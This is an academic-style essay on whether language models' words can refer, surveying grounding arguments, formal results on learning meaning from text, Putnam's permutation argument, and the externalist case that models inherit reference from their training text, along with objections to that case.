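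That seems right for a person looking at an unfamiliar stamp, who can tell that it is a stamp because they can already recognize letters and payments. A text-only model has only further relations for "letter" and "payment" too, so the stamp example doesn't show that its network of concepts connects to anything outside. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes a similar point about inferentialism, a close relative of conceptual role semantics which holds that a sentence's meaning lies in its use in reasoning. Even inferentialists need some links to the world, such as a speaker's readiness to say "this is a cat" on seeing one and to act suitably on hearing it.

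Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish relational grounding from referential grounding, and hold that the dispute about language models is really about the second. But they think that a model's embeddings differ from the arbitrary symbols of older AI programs, because the position of a word's embedding depends on how people use the word. Linguists have long suspected that such patterns of use reveal meaning, an idea known as the distributional hypothesis.

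### Titus's objection

A system could reproduce the relations among words without their meanings playing any part in how it works. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) proposes that a system understands only if the meanings of its states, and the relations among those meanings, help explain why it changes and behaves as it does. She calls this the Functioning Criterion and argues that language models probably fail it. People use words systematically, so the positions of words in text correlate strongly with their meanings, and a system that tracks only the positions will still produce sensible text.

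Her simplest example is Word2Vec, a program from 2013 that learns an embedding, or vector, for each word by predicting nearby words. To complete "Switzerland is to Swiss as Cambodia is to ...", researchers solve

vec(Switzerland) − vec(Swiss) = vec(Cambodia) − *x*

and look for the word whose vector is closest to *x*. One version of the program got 55 percent of the analogies about meaning right and 59 percent of those about grammar. Titus accepts that the vectors carry information about countries and nationalities, in the sense that they correlate with the facts. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in the same sense, but the tree doesn't use them to keep count.

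Titus also discusses a more elaborate case for Word2Vec. Psychologists described to people an outspoken philosophy graduate named Linda, who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. People tended to judge it more likely that Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia found that Word2Vec and two similar programs put the description of Linda closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller", and suggested that people's judgments might rest on representations of this kind. Titus offers a simpler explanation. Descriptions like Linda's often appear near the word "feminist", which would produce the same result even in a system that does not represent what a feminist is.

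This argument is convincing for Word2Vec, which does little more than summarize which words occur near which. It is less convincing for larger models. Titus extends it to them mainly because they too learn by predicting text, whereas Piantadosi and Hill insist that we can't infer what a system's states mean from its training objective and have to look at how the states relate to each other. Natural selection favors whatever helps animals reproduce, but to explain why a bird landed on a particular branch, we still have to mention what it saw. Likewise, a model could have become good at prediction by developing states whose meanings explain its behavior. Titus agrees that experiments on a model's internal workings could show this, but she doesn't think the ones she reviews have done so.

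Her criterion is about understanding, but the town names in a recorded railway announcement refer to towns even though the loudspeaker understands nothing. She writes that the behavior of these models "piggybacks on human capacities for meaningful language use", which someone who thinks the models' words borrow their reference from people could accept.

### Learning which expressions are equivalent

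Mathematical results show more exactly what a learner could recover from text. Bender and Koller had conceded that unit tests might teach a system something about what programs mean. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a system could learn from an unlimited number of such tests.

They consider artificial languages in which each expression *e* has a value ⟦*e* | κ⟧ in a context κ, the context being the text on either side of it. The learner never sees the values. Instead it can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one kind of question:

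ℵ(*e*, *e′* | κ) = 1 if ⟦*e* | κ⟧ = ⟦*e′* | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

The oracle reveals whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. This is a generous stand-in for reading lots of code in which programmers assert that two things are equal, or sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". The learner has to turn each expression into a representation. It succeeds if a second program, which can't consult the oracle, can always compute from two representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value there.

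Success is possible if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Arithmetic is like this, because "2+6" equals 8 whatever surrounds it. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each has the same value as the expression, and stops at the first match. That string's position in the order becomes the representation. If "8" comes before every other string that equals 8, "2+6" and "4+4" both get the position of "8", and the second program only has to check whether two positions are the same. The search always ends, because the learner will at worst reach the expression itself.

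Most languages aren't strongly transparent, because expressions such as pronouns and variables change their values from one context to another. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small programming languages to show that this can make the task impossible. Each language has its own hidden number *m*, which may be infinite. One expression checks whether a number *n* written in the program is less than *m*, and another is "True". The learner can ask whether the two have the same value for any *n*.

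Suppose that *m* is infinite. The answer is then always yes, and the learner has to stop asking at some point, having tried no *n* larger than, say, 1,000. If *m* were 1,001 instead, the learner would get the same answers and produce the same representations. But the two expressions differ at *n* = 5,000 in the language where *m* is 1,001, and they don't in the language where *m* is infinite. The representations are therefore wrong for at least one of the languages, and the same argument applies to any learner that stops after finitely many questions.

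The proof is sound, but it sets a very demanding standard, allowing no errors even about numbers too large to matter. Merrill and colleagues note that a learner could find *m* quickly if *n* had a known upper limit. A person who had only the oracle's answers would also fail. Merrill and colleagues don't claim a proof about English, though they expect the complications of natural language to make the learner's task harder.

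The positive result may tell us more about reference than the negative one. The successful learner treats "2+6" and "4+4" as having the same value, but it represents that value by a position in a list. Similarly, someone could learn that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name the same thing without learning which thing. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that if meaning is a matter of identifying objects in the real world, a system without access to the world can't understand meaning in any direct sense.

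### Reading entailment off probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation in which the first is true, so "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". Writers rarely follow the first sentence with the second, because it would add nothing, or with "John has no cats", because that would contradict it. So the probability that one sentence follows another may contain information about entailment. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, worked out how to extract this information from a model that has learned the probabilities of all texts perfectly.

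They begin with an unrealistic kind of writer, who picks each sentence at random from all those they believe, with equal chances. Let *p*(*xy*) be the probability that a text begins with sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*. Then *x* entails *y* if and only if

*p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*).

If *x* entails *y*, anyone who believes *x* and has just written it is exactly as likely to write *y* next as to repeat *x*. If *x* doesn't entail *y*, some writers who believe *x* don't believe *y* and will never write it, so *p*(*xy*) is lower than *p*(*xx*).

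Real writers try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice pointed out. In the more realistic version, a writer with beliefs *w* who has already written *x* adds *y* with a probability proportional to

exp(α *I*(*y* | *x*; *w*) − *c*(*y*)).

Here *I* is the amount that *y* would tell a reader who has taken in *x*, *c*(*y*) is the cost of writing *y*, such as its length, and α measures how much the writer cares about being informative. If $ stands for the end of the text, the test for entailment becomes

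*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$).

When *x* entails *y*, writing *y* after *x* gives the reader no new information, and neither does stopping. The left side therefore depends only on how much more effort it takes to write *y* than to stop. The right side measures the same difference in effort, because repeating *y* gives no new information either.

Estimating these probabilities by counting sentences would take an impractical amount of text for all but very short sentences. Merrill and colleagues calculated that about 10 billion sentences, roughly the amount GPT-3 learned from, would be enough for sentences of four words, but that sentences of ten words would need 10 million times as much. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences that were not in its training text, and simple models detected entailment in a toy language with three possible situations and seven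 expressions. But Merrill and colleagues doubted that real models could do this for English. The test depends on how likely someone is to write the same sentence twice in a row, and people rarely do that, so training does little to make a model's estimate of that probability accurate.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to the largest Llama 2. They used collections of sentence pairs that people had labeled for entailment, and computed

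log *p*(*xy*) − log *p*(*x*$) − log *p*(*yy*) + log *p*(*y*$),

which should be close to zero for entailment and higher otherwise. The score did distinguish the two kinds of pair well above chance, and more accurate models generally did better. But it worked backwards. In the broad collections, pairs with entailment tended to get higher scores than pairs without it. The predicted direction held only for some special cases, such as sentences with "and" and "or". The 2024 paper also reports a correction to the original theorem: a sentence that nearly contradicts the one before it can pass the test for entailment.

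The reversal probably happens because people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues found that about 0.2 to 1.9 percent of sentences, depending on the source, were entailed by the five sentences before them. A writer who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence less than about once in 100,000 sentences. Some of the sentences repeated a point for emphasis, as when a restaurant reviewer complains of finding a lemon in a beer and then insists that it was a lemon and not an orange. Others summed up a review or drew the conclusion of an argument.

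These results count against the claim that form contains no information about meaning, since the models' probabilities reflect entailment to some extent and the plain text-predictors among them were not trained to detect it. The results are weaker evidence that a learner could work out entailment from text alone, because the researchers needed labeled pairs to discover which way to read the score, and a system with only text would not have those labels.

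Knowing every entailment between sentences would not be enough to determine what their words refer to. "Arden is north of Brill" entails "Brill is south of Arden" wherever the two towns are, and even if they don't exist.

### Renaming three towns

Suppose people call a port Arden, a mining town Brill and a market town Corrie. All that a model ever reads about these towns is that Arden is 50 km from Brill, Arden is 50 km from Corrie, and Brill is 60 km from Corrie. If "Brill" instead referred to the market town and "Corrie" to the mining town, all three sentences would still be true, so this text gives no reason to prefer the usual assignment of names over the swapped one.

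This ambiguity arises because two of the distances are equal, and it goes away if all three are different. Suppose the port is 30 km from the mining town, the mining town is 40 km from the market town, and the port is 50 km from the market town. There are six ways to assign the three names to the three towns, but only the usual one makes all three sentences about these distances true, as long as phrases like "30 km from" keep their usual meanings.

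Putnam's permutation argument, from 1981, starts from the observation that those phrases are words too. Let "Arden" refer to the mining town, "Brill" to the market town and "Corrie" to the port:

| Sentence | Towns under the new names | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Arden is 30 km from Brill | mining town, market town | 40 km |
| Brill is 40 km from Corrie | market town, port | 50 km |
| Arden is 50 km from Corrie | mining town, port | 30 km |

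The sentences are now false if the distance phrases keep their usual meanings. But they are all true again if "30 km from" means 40 km apart, "40 km from" means 50 km apart, and "50 km from" means 30 km apart, even though no name refers to its usual town.

The same method works for any one-to-one reshuffling of the things in the world, which sends each thing *a* to some thing *h*(*a*). Every name of *a* now refers to *h*(*a*), and every predicate is now true of *h*(*a*) exactly when it used to be true of *a*. Relations are reinterpreted in the same way. Every simple sentence then keeps its truth value, and so does anything built from simple sentences with words like "not", "and" and "every". More text doesn't help fix what the words refer to. If the training text also includes "Arden has a harbor", then "has a harbor" is reinterpreted to be true of the mining town.

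Putnam showed that the trick can even preserve a sentence's truth value in every possible situation. He reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that, in the actual world, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to trees. In situations where some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the two words have their usual referents. Where no cat is on a mat, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks. No cherry is on a quark, so the sentence is false, as it is under the usual interpretation.

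The mathematician Max Newman raised a closely related objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied that any collection with the right number of things has any structure you like. For example, if we call one pair of three spoons "30-related", another pair "40-related" and the last pair "50-related", the spoons have the same pattern of relations as the towns Arden, Brill and Corrie. So if we learned from a text only that some things stand in some relations with this pattern, we would learn hardly more than that there are at least three things. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

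Philosophers usually conclude from the permutation argument that something besides the truth of our sentences helps to fix what our words refer to, and few conclude that "cat" might really refer to cherries. An obvious candidate is causation, since cats and not cherries have caused people to say "cat". Putnam objected that a sentence about what causes what is just more text, and that "causes" can be reinterpreted along with everything else. David Lewis, among others, answered that on a causal theory words refer because the causal relation actually holds, not because a sentence about causes is true. This answer seems right, and it means that the permutation argument isn't a special problem for language models. The argument shows that relations among words aren't enough to fix reference for anyone, and leaves open whether a model's words have whatever else is needed.

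### Matching words to the world

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard is more optimistic about what relations can do. In a reply to the octopus argument, he imagines a radio that picks up talk programs and contains a language model and a single-pixel camera. Its task is to learn what color words refer to. From the programs it learns that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts and that "yellow" and "turquoise" occur in somewhat different ones. Eventually the distances between its color words closely match the similarities people see between colors. The camera supplies a second set of distances, between the colors themselves. If the two arrangements have the same shape, the radio can align them to work out which word goes with which color, without being given any examples of words paired with colors.

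This works only if the structure is asymmetric enough that no reshuffling of the words preserves it. In practice, any reshuffling must also change the structure by more than the errors in the match. Søgaard's only exception is the case where the color words all lie at equal distances from one another on a sphere. That is too narrow, because in the first version of the town example the distances were not all equal and two of the names could still be swapped. A large vocabulary may well be asymmetric enough. Søgaard points out that programs can match the words of two languages without translated examples, often with a precision above 85 percent, and he adds evidence that language models and vision models arrange concepts in similar ways.

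The matching also depends on people describing things as they are, which they often don't do. They mention black sheep far more often than the proportion of black sheep would suggest, because white ones are not worth remarking on. Søgaard thinks that a good enough model could learn to correct for such biases. This is possible, but the model would have to learn about the biases from text too.

A bigger assumption is that the learner has something to match its words to. The radio has a camera, so it isn't a text-only learner, and neither is the statistician octopus. Søgaard shows at most that the structure of a text-only model's vocabulary would let someone else who has access to colors work out what the words stand for. That would be an important discovery, and it would undermine Bender and Koller's claim that the information isn't there. But working out what words refer to isn't what makes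 them refer, since an inscription deciphered by archaeologists already referred to things before they deciphered it.

The matching also takes the relevant relations for granted. The radio example assumes that closeness between words corresponds to similarity between colors, but a scrambled assignment would fit some artificial relation between colors just as well. Putnam and Newman question this assumption. Lewis answered that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that an interpretation is better if its words stand for the natural ones. On his view, "40 km apart" is a far better candidate for the meaning of a distance phrase than an arbitrary list of pairs of towns. If he is right, asymmetric structure can narrow down reference a great deal. But the naturalness of a relation is a fact about the world, so even then relations among words don't fix reference by themselves.

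Finally, the best match need not be the referent. The view that a word refers to whatever best fits its place in the whole network is a large-scale form of descriptivism, and it faces Kripke's objections to descriptivism. If nearly everything people had written about Gödel were true of Schmidt instead, the best match for "Gödel" would be Schmidt, but they would still have been writing about Gödel. Twin Earth raises the same difficulty for "water". Two models could learn from identical libraries, one written on Earth and the other on Twin Earth, and H2O would fit the word's place in the first network exactly as well as XYZ fits its place in the second. If the two models' words refer to different liquids, it is because the people who wrote each library were writing about the liquid around them.

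## The argument that models inherit reference from their training text

Mandelkern and Linzen think that the strings in a model's training data, like the words in the Earth and Twin Earth libraries, have histories that connect them to things, so sceptics are wrong to describe them as bare strings of symbols. A word in a model's output may refer because of that word's history in the training text.

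### Luke and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen call the friend in the logic class Luke. They suppose that he first heard of Peano in a one-sentence article, where he read that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. So the one substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is false, and his description of Peano fits Gödel. He couldn't tell the two apart. Yet when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano.

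Mandelkern and Linzen adapt a reply from Kripke to argue that Luke's word "Peano" doesn't get its reference from a true belief that the man's contemporaries called him that. If people at the time had called both Peano and Gödel "Georg Kreisel", and their present names had come later, Luke's word would still refer to Peano. Luke does know that people around him call somebody "Peano", but that can secure the reference only if their word already refers to someone.

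The argument for language models then has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano.
2. Luke has no experience of Peano, no ability to recognize him and no accurate information about him, so a word can refer without any of these.
3. Luke's word refers to Peano because its history leads back through his speech community to Peano.
4. The words in a model's training text have histories of the same kind.
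5. A model that learns from this text continues those histories in the way that reference requires.
6. So the word "Peano" in the model's output refers to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen defend the argument as far as the claim that the training text has the right kind of history. Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) denies that such histories generally ground reference. Mandelkern and Linzen say they can't settle the tricky question of whether a model continues the histories in the right way. They firmly conclude only that a model's receiving nothing but strings doesn't imply that its words cannot refer. The model has no access to the histories of its words, but neither does Luke, who wrongly thinks that his word leads back to whoever proved incompleteness.

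Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to this view by imagining a model that learned only from ant trails that happened to match the text of Wikipedia exactly. This model and one that learned from Wikipedia could be identical inside and produce the same output, yet on this view only the second model's words could refer. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this consequence, because Twin Earth already commits externalists to saying that identical speakers can refer to different things. Anyone who can't believe that the two models differ in this way has a reason to doubt externalism in general.

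Baggio and Murphy also object that models process tokens, which often aren't words. GPT-4's tokenizer, for instance, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" has no history of referring to anything. This objection seems weak. A telegraph operator sends "Peano" as dots and dashes, none of which refers to anybody, but the word they spell refers to Peano.

Luke differs from a model in a more serious way. He knows nothing accurate about Peano, but he speaks English, has met many people and knows roughly what a proof is. His case shows that a speaker can refer with a particular name without contact with its referent, but not that a system could produce words that refer without contact with the referents of any of them.

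### Izzy's screen

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a case that removes most of Luke's advantages. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and lets him send messages using his brainwaves. He learns to use it competently. He asks people to get him out, and he can also write that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano. If externalism is right, his isolation doesn't prevent this, because the word's history connects it to Peano.

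If this judgment is correct, someone can use words that refer without having perceived any of the things they stand for. But Izzy differs from a model in having a human brain and wanting to leave the chamber, so readers will assume that he means what he writes and intends to use words as other people do. Someone who doubts that a model has such intentions can agree about Izzy and still deny that the model's words refer.

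Izzy can also write to people, who can tell him that it was really Gödel. A model has no such exchanges during pretraining. A closer parallel is a second prisoner whose screen shows the beginning of one text after another, and who gets a small reward whenever he guesses the next word. He never sends or receives a message. Even if he became very good at guessing, it would be much less clear that he had joined a speech community. A chatbot falls between the two prisoners, since people write to it and it answers them.

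Izzy's situation is also much like the octopus's, but Bender and Koller expect readers to conclude that the octopus's messages mean nothing, while Mandelkern and Linzen expect them to conclude that Izzy's words refer. If readers do judge the cases differently, it may be because Izzy is human or because the octopus is impersonating someone, so neither story is a very reliable guide to language models.

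### Belonging to a speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen think the central question is whether a model belongs to a speech community in a way that gives its words the right history. They think models such as ChatGPT look more like Luke than like the ants, because these models interact with people in apparently ordinary ways. They treat this only as initial evidence. An earlier draft, *Do Language Models Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023), made the stronger claim that a model is probably part of a community that uses "Peano" to refer to Peano.

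Membership in a language community might require more than ordinary-looking conversation. Members may have to draw the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Models should be able to do this, since they are best placed to learn connections between words. Members may also have to intend, at least implicitly, to use words as their community does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have such an intention.

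The term "speech community" is rather vague. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that they use it in an idealized sense, and that a model with varied training data might belong to many communities. Membership may also be too strong a condition for reference, since the words from the loudspeaker at the railway station refer even though the loudspeaker doesn't belong to any speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen note that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that models' words refer but deny that models are members of a speech community.

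People can also learn words from a model, and *Technohybridism* (2026) asks how a community's own use of language changes once model outputs re-enter it. Suppose Luke had read his one false sentence in a chatbot's answer instead of an article. He would surely still be talking about Peano when he repeated it. If he had picked up the name from the ants' trail, it would be much less clear whom he was talking about, if anyone. This difference suggests that the chatbot's output carries the history of the name in a way that the trail doesn't. A sceptic could reply that the chatbot merely passes on a string that Luke, as a member of the community, can use to refer, but a book does the same, and the names in books still refer.

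### Taking correction

Years before large language models existed, DeVault, Oved and Stone (2006), in *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use*, asked what it would take for a program to mean what it says. Their program, COREF, tries to get a user to identify one of four objects on a screen. In their example, the object is a solid red rectangle that is slightly longer than it is wide. COREF classifies an object *x* as a square when

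*x* is a rectangle and length(*x*) / width(*x*) ≤ 1 + ε,

where ε allows for errors in measurement. This rectangle passes the test, so COREF tells the user that it's a square. The user eventually answers that there is no square. COREF can't interpret this and ignores it, and then adds that the square is solid.

DeVault and colleagues hold that we shouldn't deny meaning to a machine on grounds that would also count against its human users. They think that COREF doesn't mean *square* by "square", but not because its formula doesn't fit exactly the squares, because it can't reliably recognize squares, or because it has never perceived one. People can be just as ignorant about elms and still ask whether a tree is an elm.

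They propose that meaning something by a word requires what they call societal grounding. The speaker represents the word's meaning with an internal symbol, which gets that meaning either from the speaker's own perception or from another member of the community. The speaker must also be committed to keeping the symbol in line with the evidence, by reconciling their beliefs and ways of classifying things with what they perceive and what other people credibly assert about it. COREF lacks this commitment. An improved version would ask the user whether the solid object isn't a square, and adjust ε if the user said no.

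Current chatbots do better than COREF by this standard. A chatbot that calls a rectangle a square will usually accept the correction and use the word properly for the rest of the conversation. But the correction normally leaves the underlying model unchanged, so another user may have to correct the same mistake. The model changes during pretraining, but it learns to predict both careless and expert uses of a word.

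DeVault and colleagues' condition is about what a speaker means, and it seems too strict as a condition on what a word refers to. If Luke's teacher told him about Gödel and he stubbornly ignored her, he would still be saying something false about Peano. DeVault and colleagues themselves suspect that when COREF calls the rectangle a square, it is "understood and wrong". COREF can be wrong only if the word "square" in its message is true of squares. That suggests the word can keep its usual meaning even though COREF doesn't mean *square* by it.

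### Chatbots and bare language models

Mandelkern and Linzen contrast their view with the philosopher Patrick Butlin's, who argued in 2021 that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models. Butlin thinks that what a system can represent depends on its function. For example, a medical chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care does its job well only if it gets symptoms such as rashes right, so representing rashes serves its function. It can share the human concept of a rash by relying on what people tell it and accepting correction.

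GPT-3's function was to continue a text. Butlin argues that it could do this by representing the word "rash" and the words that tend to occur with it, without representing rashes. People can also use GPT-3 to answer medical questions, but Butlin holds that a use can't determine what a system represents if it played no part in shaping the system.

The distinction is harder to apply now, because developers often fine-tune the same model that they pretrained. If they reward it for accurate answers about rashes, that accuracy has helped to shape the model. A fine-tuned assistant would therefore be a better candidate on Butlin's view than the pretrained model it came from. But Butlin is mainly concerned with which concepts a system has, and a pretrained model's words may refer even if the model lacks the corresponding concepts.

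### Do words refer at all?

Baggio and Murphy challenge the assumption that reference is a relation between words and things in the external world. As internalists, they think words work more like instructions to the mental systems people use to think, plan and reason. On their view, people can communicate because their internal languages overlap enough, not because they share a language whose words are causally connected to things. They agree with Strawson that referring is something people do, rather than words. "Lion" on its own refers to nothing, although someone can use "that lion" to refer to a lion.

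Baggio and Murphy accept that Luke says something false, but they explain this in terms of our internal models of the world. They conclude that neither language models nor the models' words refer. On this view, the string "Peano" in Luke's message doesn't refer either. Luke himself can refer, because he has intentions and the mental structures that connect language to the world, which Baggio and Murphy think language models lack. Their claim about language models concerns speaker's reference, which Mandelkern and Linzen set aside. Someone who agrees with Strawson can also still say that "Kyoto" refers to a city, as shorthand for saying that English speakers use it to refer to that city.

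Baggio and Murphy offer an example that they think externalists can't explain. Suppose John and James are chasing each other. John chases James athletically but not skilfully, while James chases John skilfully but not athletically. No single event could be both skilful and not skilful, so Baggio and Murphy think we learn more from these descriptions about human cognition than about the external world. An externalist could reply that two chases are going on at once, one by John and one by James.

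Baggio and Murphy also see a practical problem with denying that models' words refer. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano refers to nobody, then the claim that Peano taught in Bologna is false only as readers interpret it. Baggio and Murphy want to say that the text itself is false. They suggest that a model's output can be about the same subject as it would be if a person had written it, so a summary of research on electrons is about electrons even though the model can't refer to them. Here they seem to concede most of what Mandelkern and Linzen want. If the summary is about electrons because human language has the word "electron" for them, its subject doesn't depend on the model's intentions or on how a particular reader interprets it.

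### Names, kinds, adjectives and "here"

Baggio and Murphy are more persuasive when they say that the argument covers only some kinds of words. Mandelkern and Linzen mostly discuss names and natural kind terms, such as "Peano", "water" and "elm", and don't say how far the argument extends. The argument works best for names. When people use "Peano" for the mathematician, it normally refers to the same man each time, so a new use can inherit the referent of earlier ones.

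Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a model can inherit the reference of a kind term like "gold", since people pass the word on as they do a name. Koch extends the argument to social kinds such as "money" and "point guard". Someone can introduce a word through examples and intend it to apply to everything of the same type, whether the examples have a chemical or a social property in common. That is plausible for "money", but Baggio and Murphy doubt that the history of "democracy" leads back to anything in the world. They think it leads to people's concepts. An externalist could answer that "democracy" refers to a type of government, but people have applied the word to such different governments that they may never have settled on one type.

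The history of an ambiguous word isn't enough to settle what it refers to. If a model outputs "Kim won't eat the kiwi", "kiwi" has one history that leads to a fruit and another that leads to a bird. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the surrounding text usually shows which meaning is relevant, and cite evidence that the internal vectors for an ambiguous word in BERT, an earlier language model, form separate clusters for its different senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model represents "bat" by the same vector whatever it means. That is true of the vector a model like BERT starts with, but later processing changes it according to the surrounding words. The clusters are a more promising way to settle reference than the surrounding text alone, because they are part of the process that produces the output and don't just help a reader guess.

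Adjectives such as "tall" are more difficult. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a babysitter who says that Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, is quite tall. She is right if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but not if she is comparing him with people in general. The history of "tall" connects the word to height but doesn't settle which comparison she is making. The user's question or an earlier sentence can supply the comparison for a model's output, but if nothing in the text does, the output's content may be indeterminate. By contrast, scientists used "radioactive" for a property they had found in certain materials, and the word can pass from one user to another much as a kind term does.

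"Here" has no fixed referent for a model to inherit. People have used it for countless places, and they pass on a rule, roughly that "here" refers to the place where the speaker is. Baggio and Murphy ask where a language model is supposed to be. Even if it is in the data center running it, a chatbot that outputs "It's raining here" is probably not describing the weather there. "This" often depends on what a speaker is pointing at, and a text-only model can't point at anything.

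The words "here" and "this" can get their referents from the surrounding text. If a model describes Kyoto and adds that the winters here are cold, "here" plausibly refers to Kyoto, provided that "Kyoto" does. Similarly, "this proof" can refer to a proof in the previous paragraph. The model inherits the rule for using each word from its training text, and the surrounding text supplies the context needed to apply it.

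Words such as "every", "not" and "must" don't refer to things in any ordinary sense, but they affect whether sentences are true. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green objects that Koch's argument leaves these words out, and proposes one that covers every word. It relies on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a particular language, in accordance with its grammar. Green can perform one with the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" by treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb, without knowing that it means "the dog barks". The words still have their usual meanings, unlike dust that happens to settle into the same shape. Since language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts too and that their words keep their usual meanings.

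But sensitivity to grammar doesn't determine which language someone is using. Another language could have the same grammar as Swahili and use "mbwa" for cats. Green's sentence is about a dog because Green got it from Swahili, and if a model's words are English, that is presumably because it learned from English text. So Green's argument seems to rely on the same kind of history as Mandelkern and Linzen's, although it would let a model inherit the meanings of words that don't refer.

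## Which cause in the chain a word refers to

The causal history of Luke's word "Peano" includes the article he read, the article's writer, the books the writer used, Peano himself and Peano's parents. All of these helped cause Luke's text message, but the name refers only to Peano. Any theory on which words refer because of their causes therefore faces the selection problem of explaining what makes one cause, rather than another, the referent.

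The philosopher Donald Davidson observed that two questions are open here. The first is how much of a cause matters. Someone who sees a cow and says "cow" is responding to a cow, but also to a mammal and to a brown hide. The second is how far back to look, since light from the cow reached the speaker's eyes before the word came out, and earlier events brought the cow there. The first question comes up for a language model's word "water", because wherever there is water there is also oxygen. The second comes up for its word "Paris", because a great deal of text lies between the city and the model's use of the word.

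### Water and oxygen

Ostertag objects to Mandelkern and Linzen's use of "naive externalism", his name for the view that a word's history is enough by itself to ground its reference. He grants that they don't explicitly endorse this view, but they do present it as a promising way to show that a model's words refer.

His argument relies on the philosopher Peter Lipton's account of explanation. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. For example, paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Suppose John has paresis, José and Maryan don't, and only John had untreated syphilis. John's untreated syphilis explains why he got paresis and the other two didn't, even though only about one in ten people with untreated syphilis develop paresis.

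Mandelkern and Linzen's treatment of Twin Earth passes this test. If there is no XYZ in our part of the universe, then H2O is part of the history of our word "water" and XYZ isn't, which explains why the word refers to H2O and not XYZ. Ostertag then asks why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Every sample of water anyone has named, drunk or pointed at contained oxygen, so oxygen has also been part of the word's history from the beginning. Being part of that history therefore doesn't distinguish H2O from oxygen.

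Ostertag tries several repairs on the naive externalist's behalf. One is to trace our uses of "water" back to H2O, or to an event in which somebody named it, but they trace back to oxygen in the same way. Another appeals to deference. The whole community can't defer to itself, but it can defer to chemists, who use "water" in the presence of H2O. However, they are then in the presence of oxygen too. A further repair proposes that chemists use "water" only for pure samples of H2O, and don't use it only for pure samples of oxygen. But a chemist who asks for a glass of water will accept tap water, which isn't pure. The last repair therefore counts only what chemists say in scientific communication.

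Ostertag thinks this fails too. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to exactly the right class of uses, and it is hard to see how they could without the beliefs and abilities that the naive externalist wants to leave out. Chemists also vary in how they use "water" at work. In an example Ostertag takes from Michael Weisberg, a chemist asks a colleague for more warm water to keep a reaction at a steady temperature, and anything that is mostly H2O with a normal mix of isotopes will do. In an experiment very sensitive to isotopes, the same request would mean something else.

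Weisberg's example shows that "water" has no single precise standard, but it doesn't make oxygen a serious candidate for its referent. No chemist would accept a cylinder of oxygen as water in any experiment. This seems to answer Ostertag's question, but the answer relies on what chemists can tell apart, so it gives up naive externalism. It may not give up anything Mandelkern and Linzen need. They deny that the person who uses a word must be able to recognize its referent, which is compatible with requiring that someone else in the community can.

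They also describe a model's inputs as having histories of "referential use". This excludes oxygen, which has been present throughout the history of "water" but isn't what people have used the word to refer to. The description would be circular as an explanation of what reference is. That isn't a problem for the argument about models, which rests only on the assumption that the words in the training text refer and doesn't require an explanation of why they do.

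Someone might also reject Lipton's account and say that "because its history leads back to H2O" can be a good answer to why "water" refers to H2O, even if it doesn't answer every question of the form "why this and not that?" Ostertag replies, fairly it seems, that this answer explains very little once everybody has noticed that the history leads back to oxygen too.

Ostertag accepts that if models can have intentions to refer, or if deference to earlier usage isn't essential to reference, then nothing in principle stops their outputs from referring. He doubts that either condition holds, but he doesn't conclude that models' words cannot refer. In his argument about oxygen, he objects only to inferring a word's reference from its history without first settling these questions.

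### The qua problem

Philosophers noticed a very similar difficulty long before anyone applied it to language models. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny called it the qua problem, from the Latin word for "as". Suppose someone points at an echidna, a spiny animal, and introduces a name for that kind of thing. The echidna is also a monotreme (a mammal that lays eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate, so we need to explain why the new word applies to echidnas and not to all vertebrates. Proper names raise the same question. For most of history people had seen only one side of the Moon, yet they named the whole Moon.

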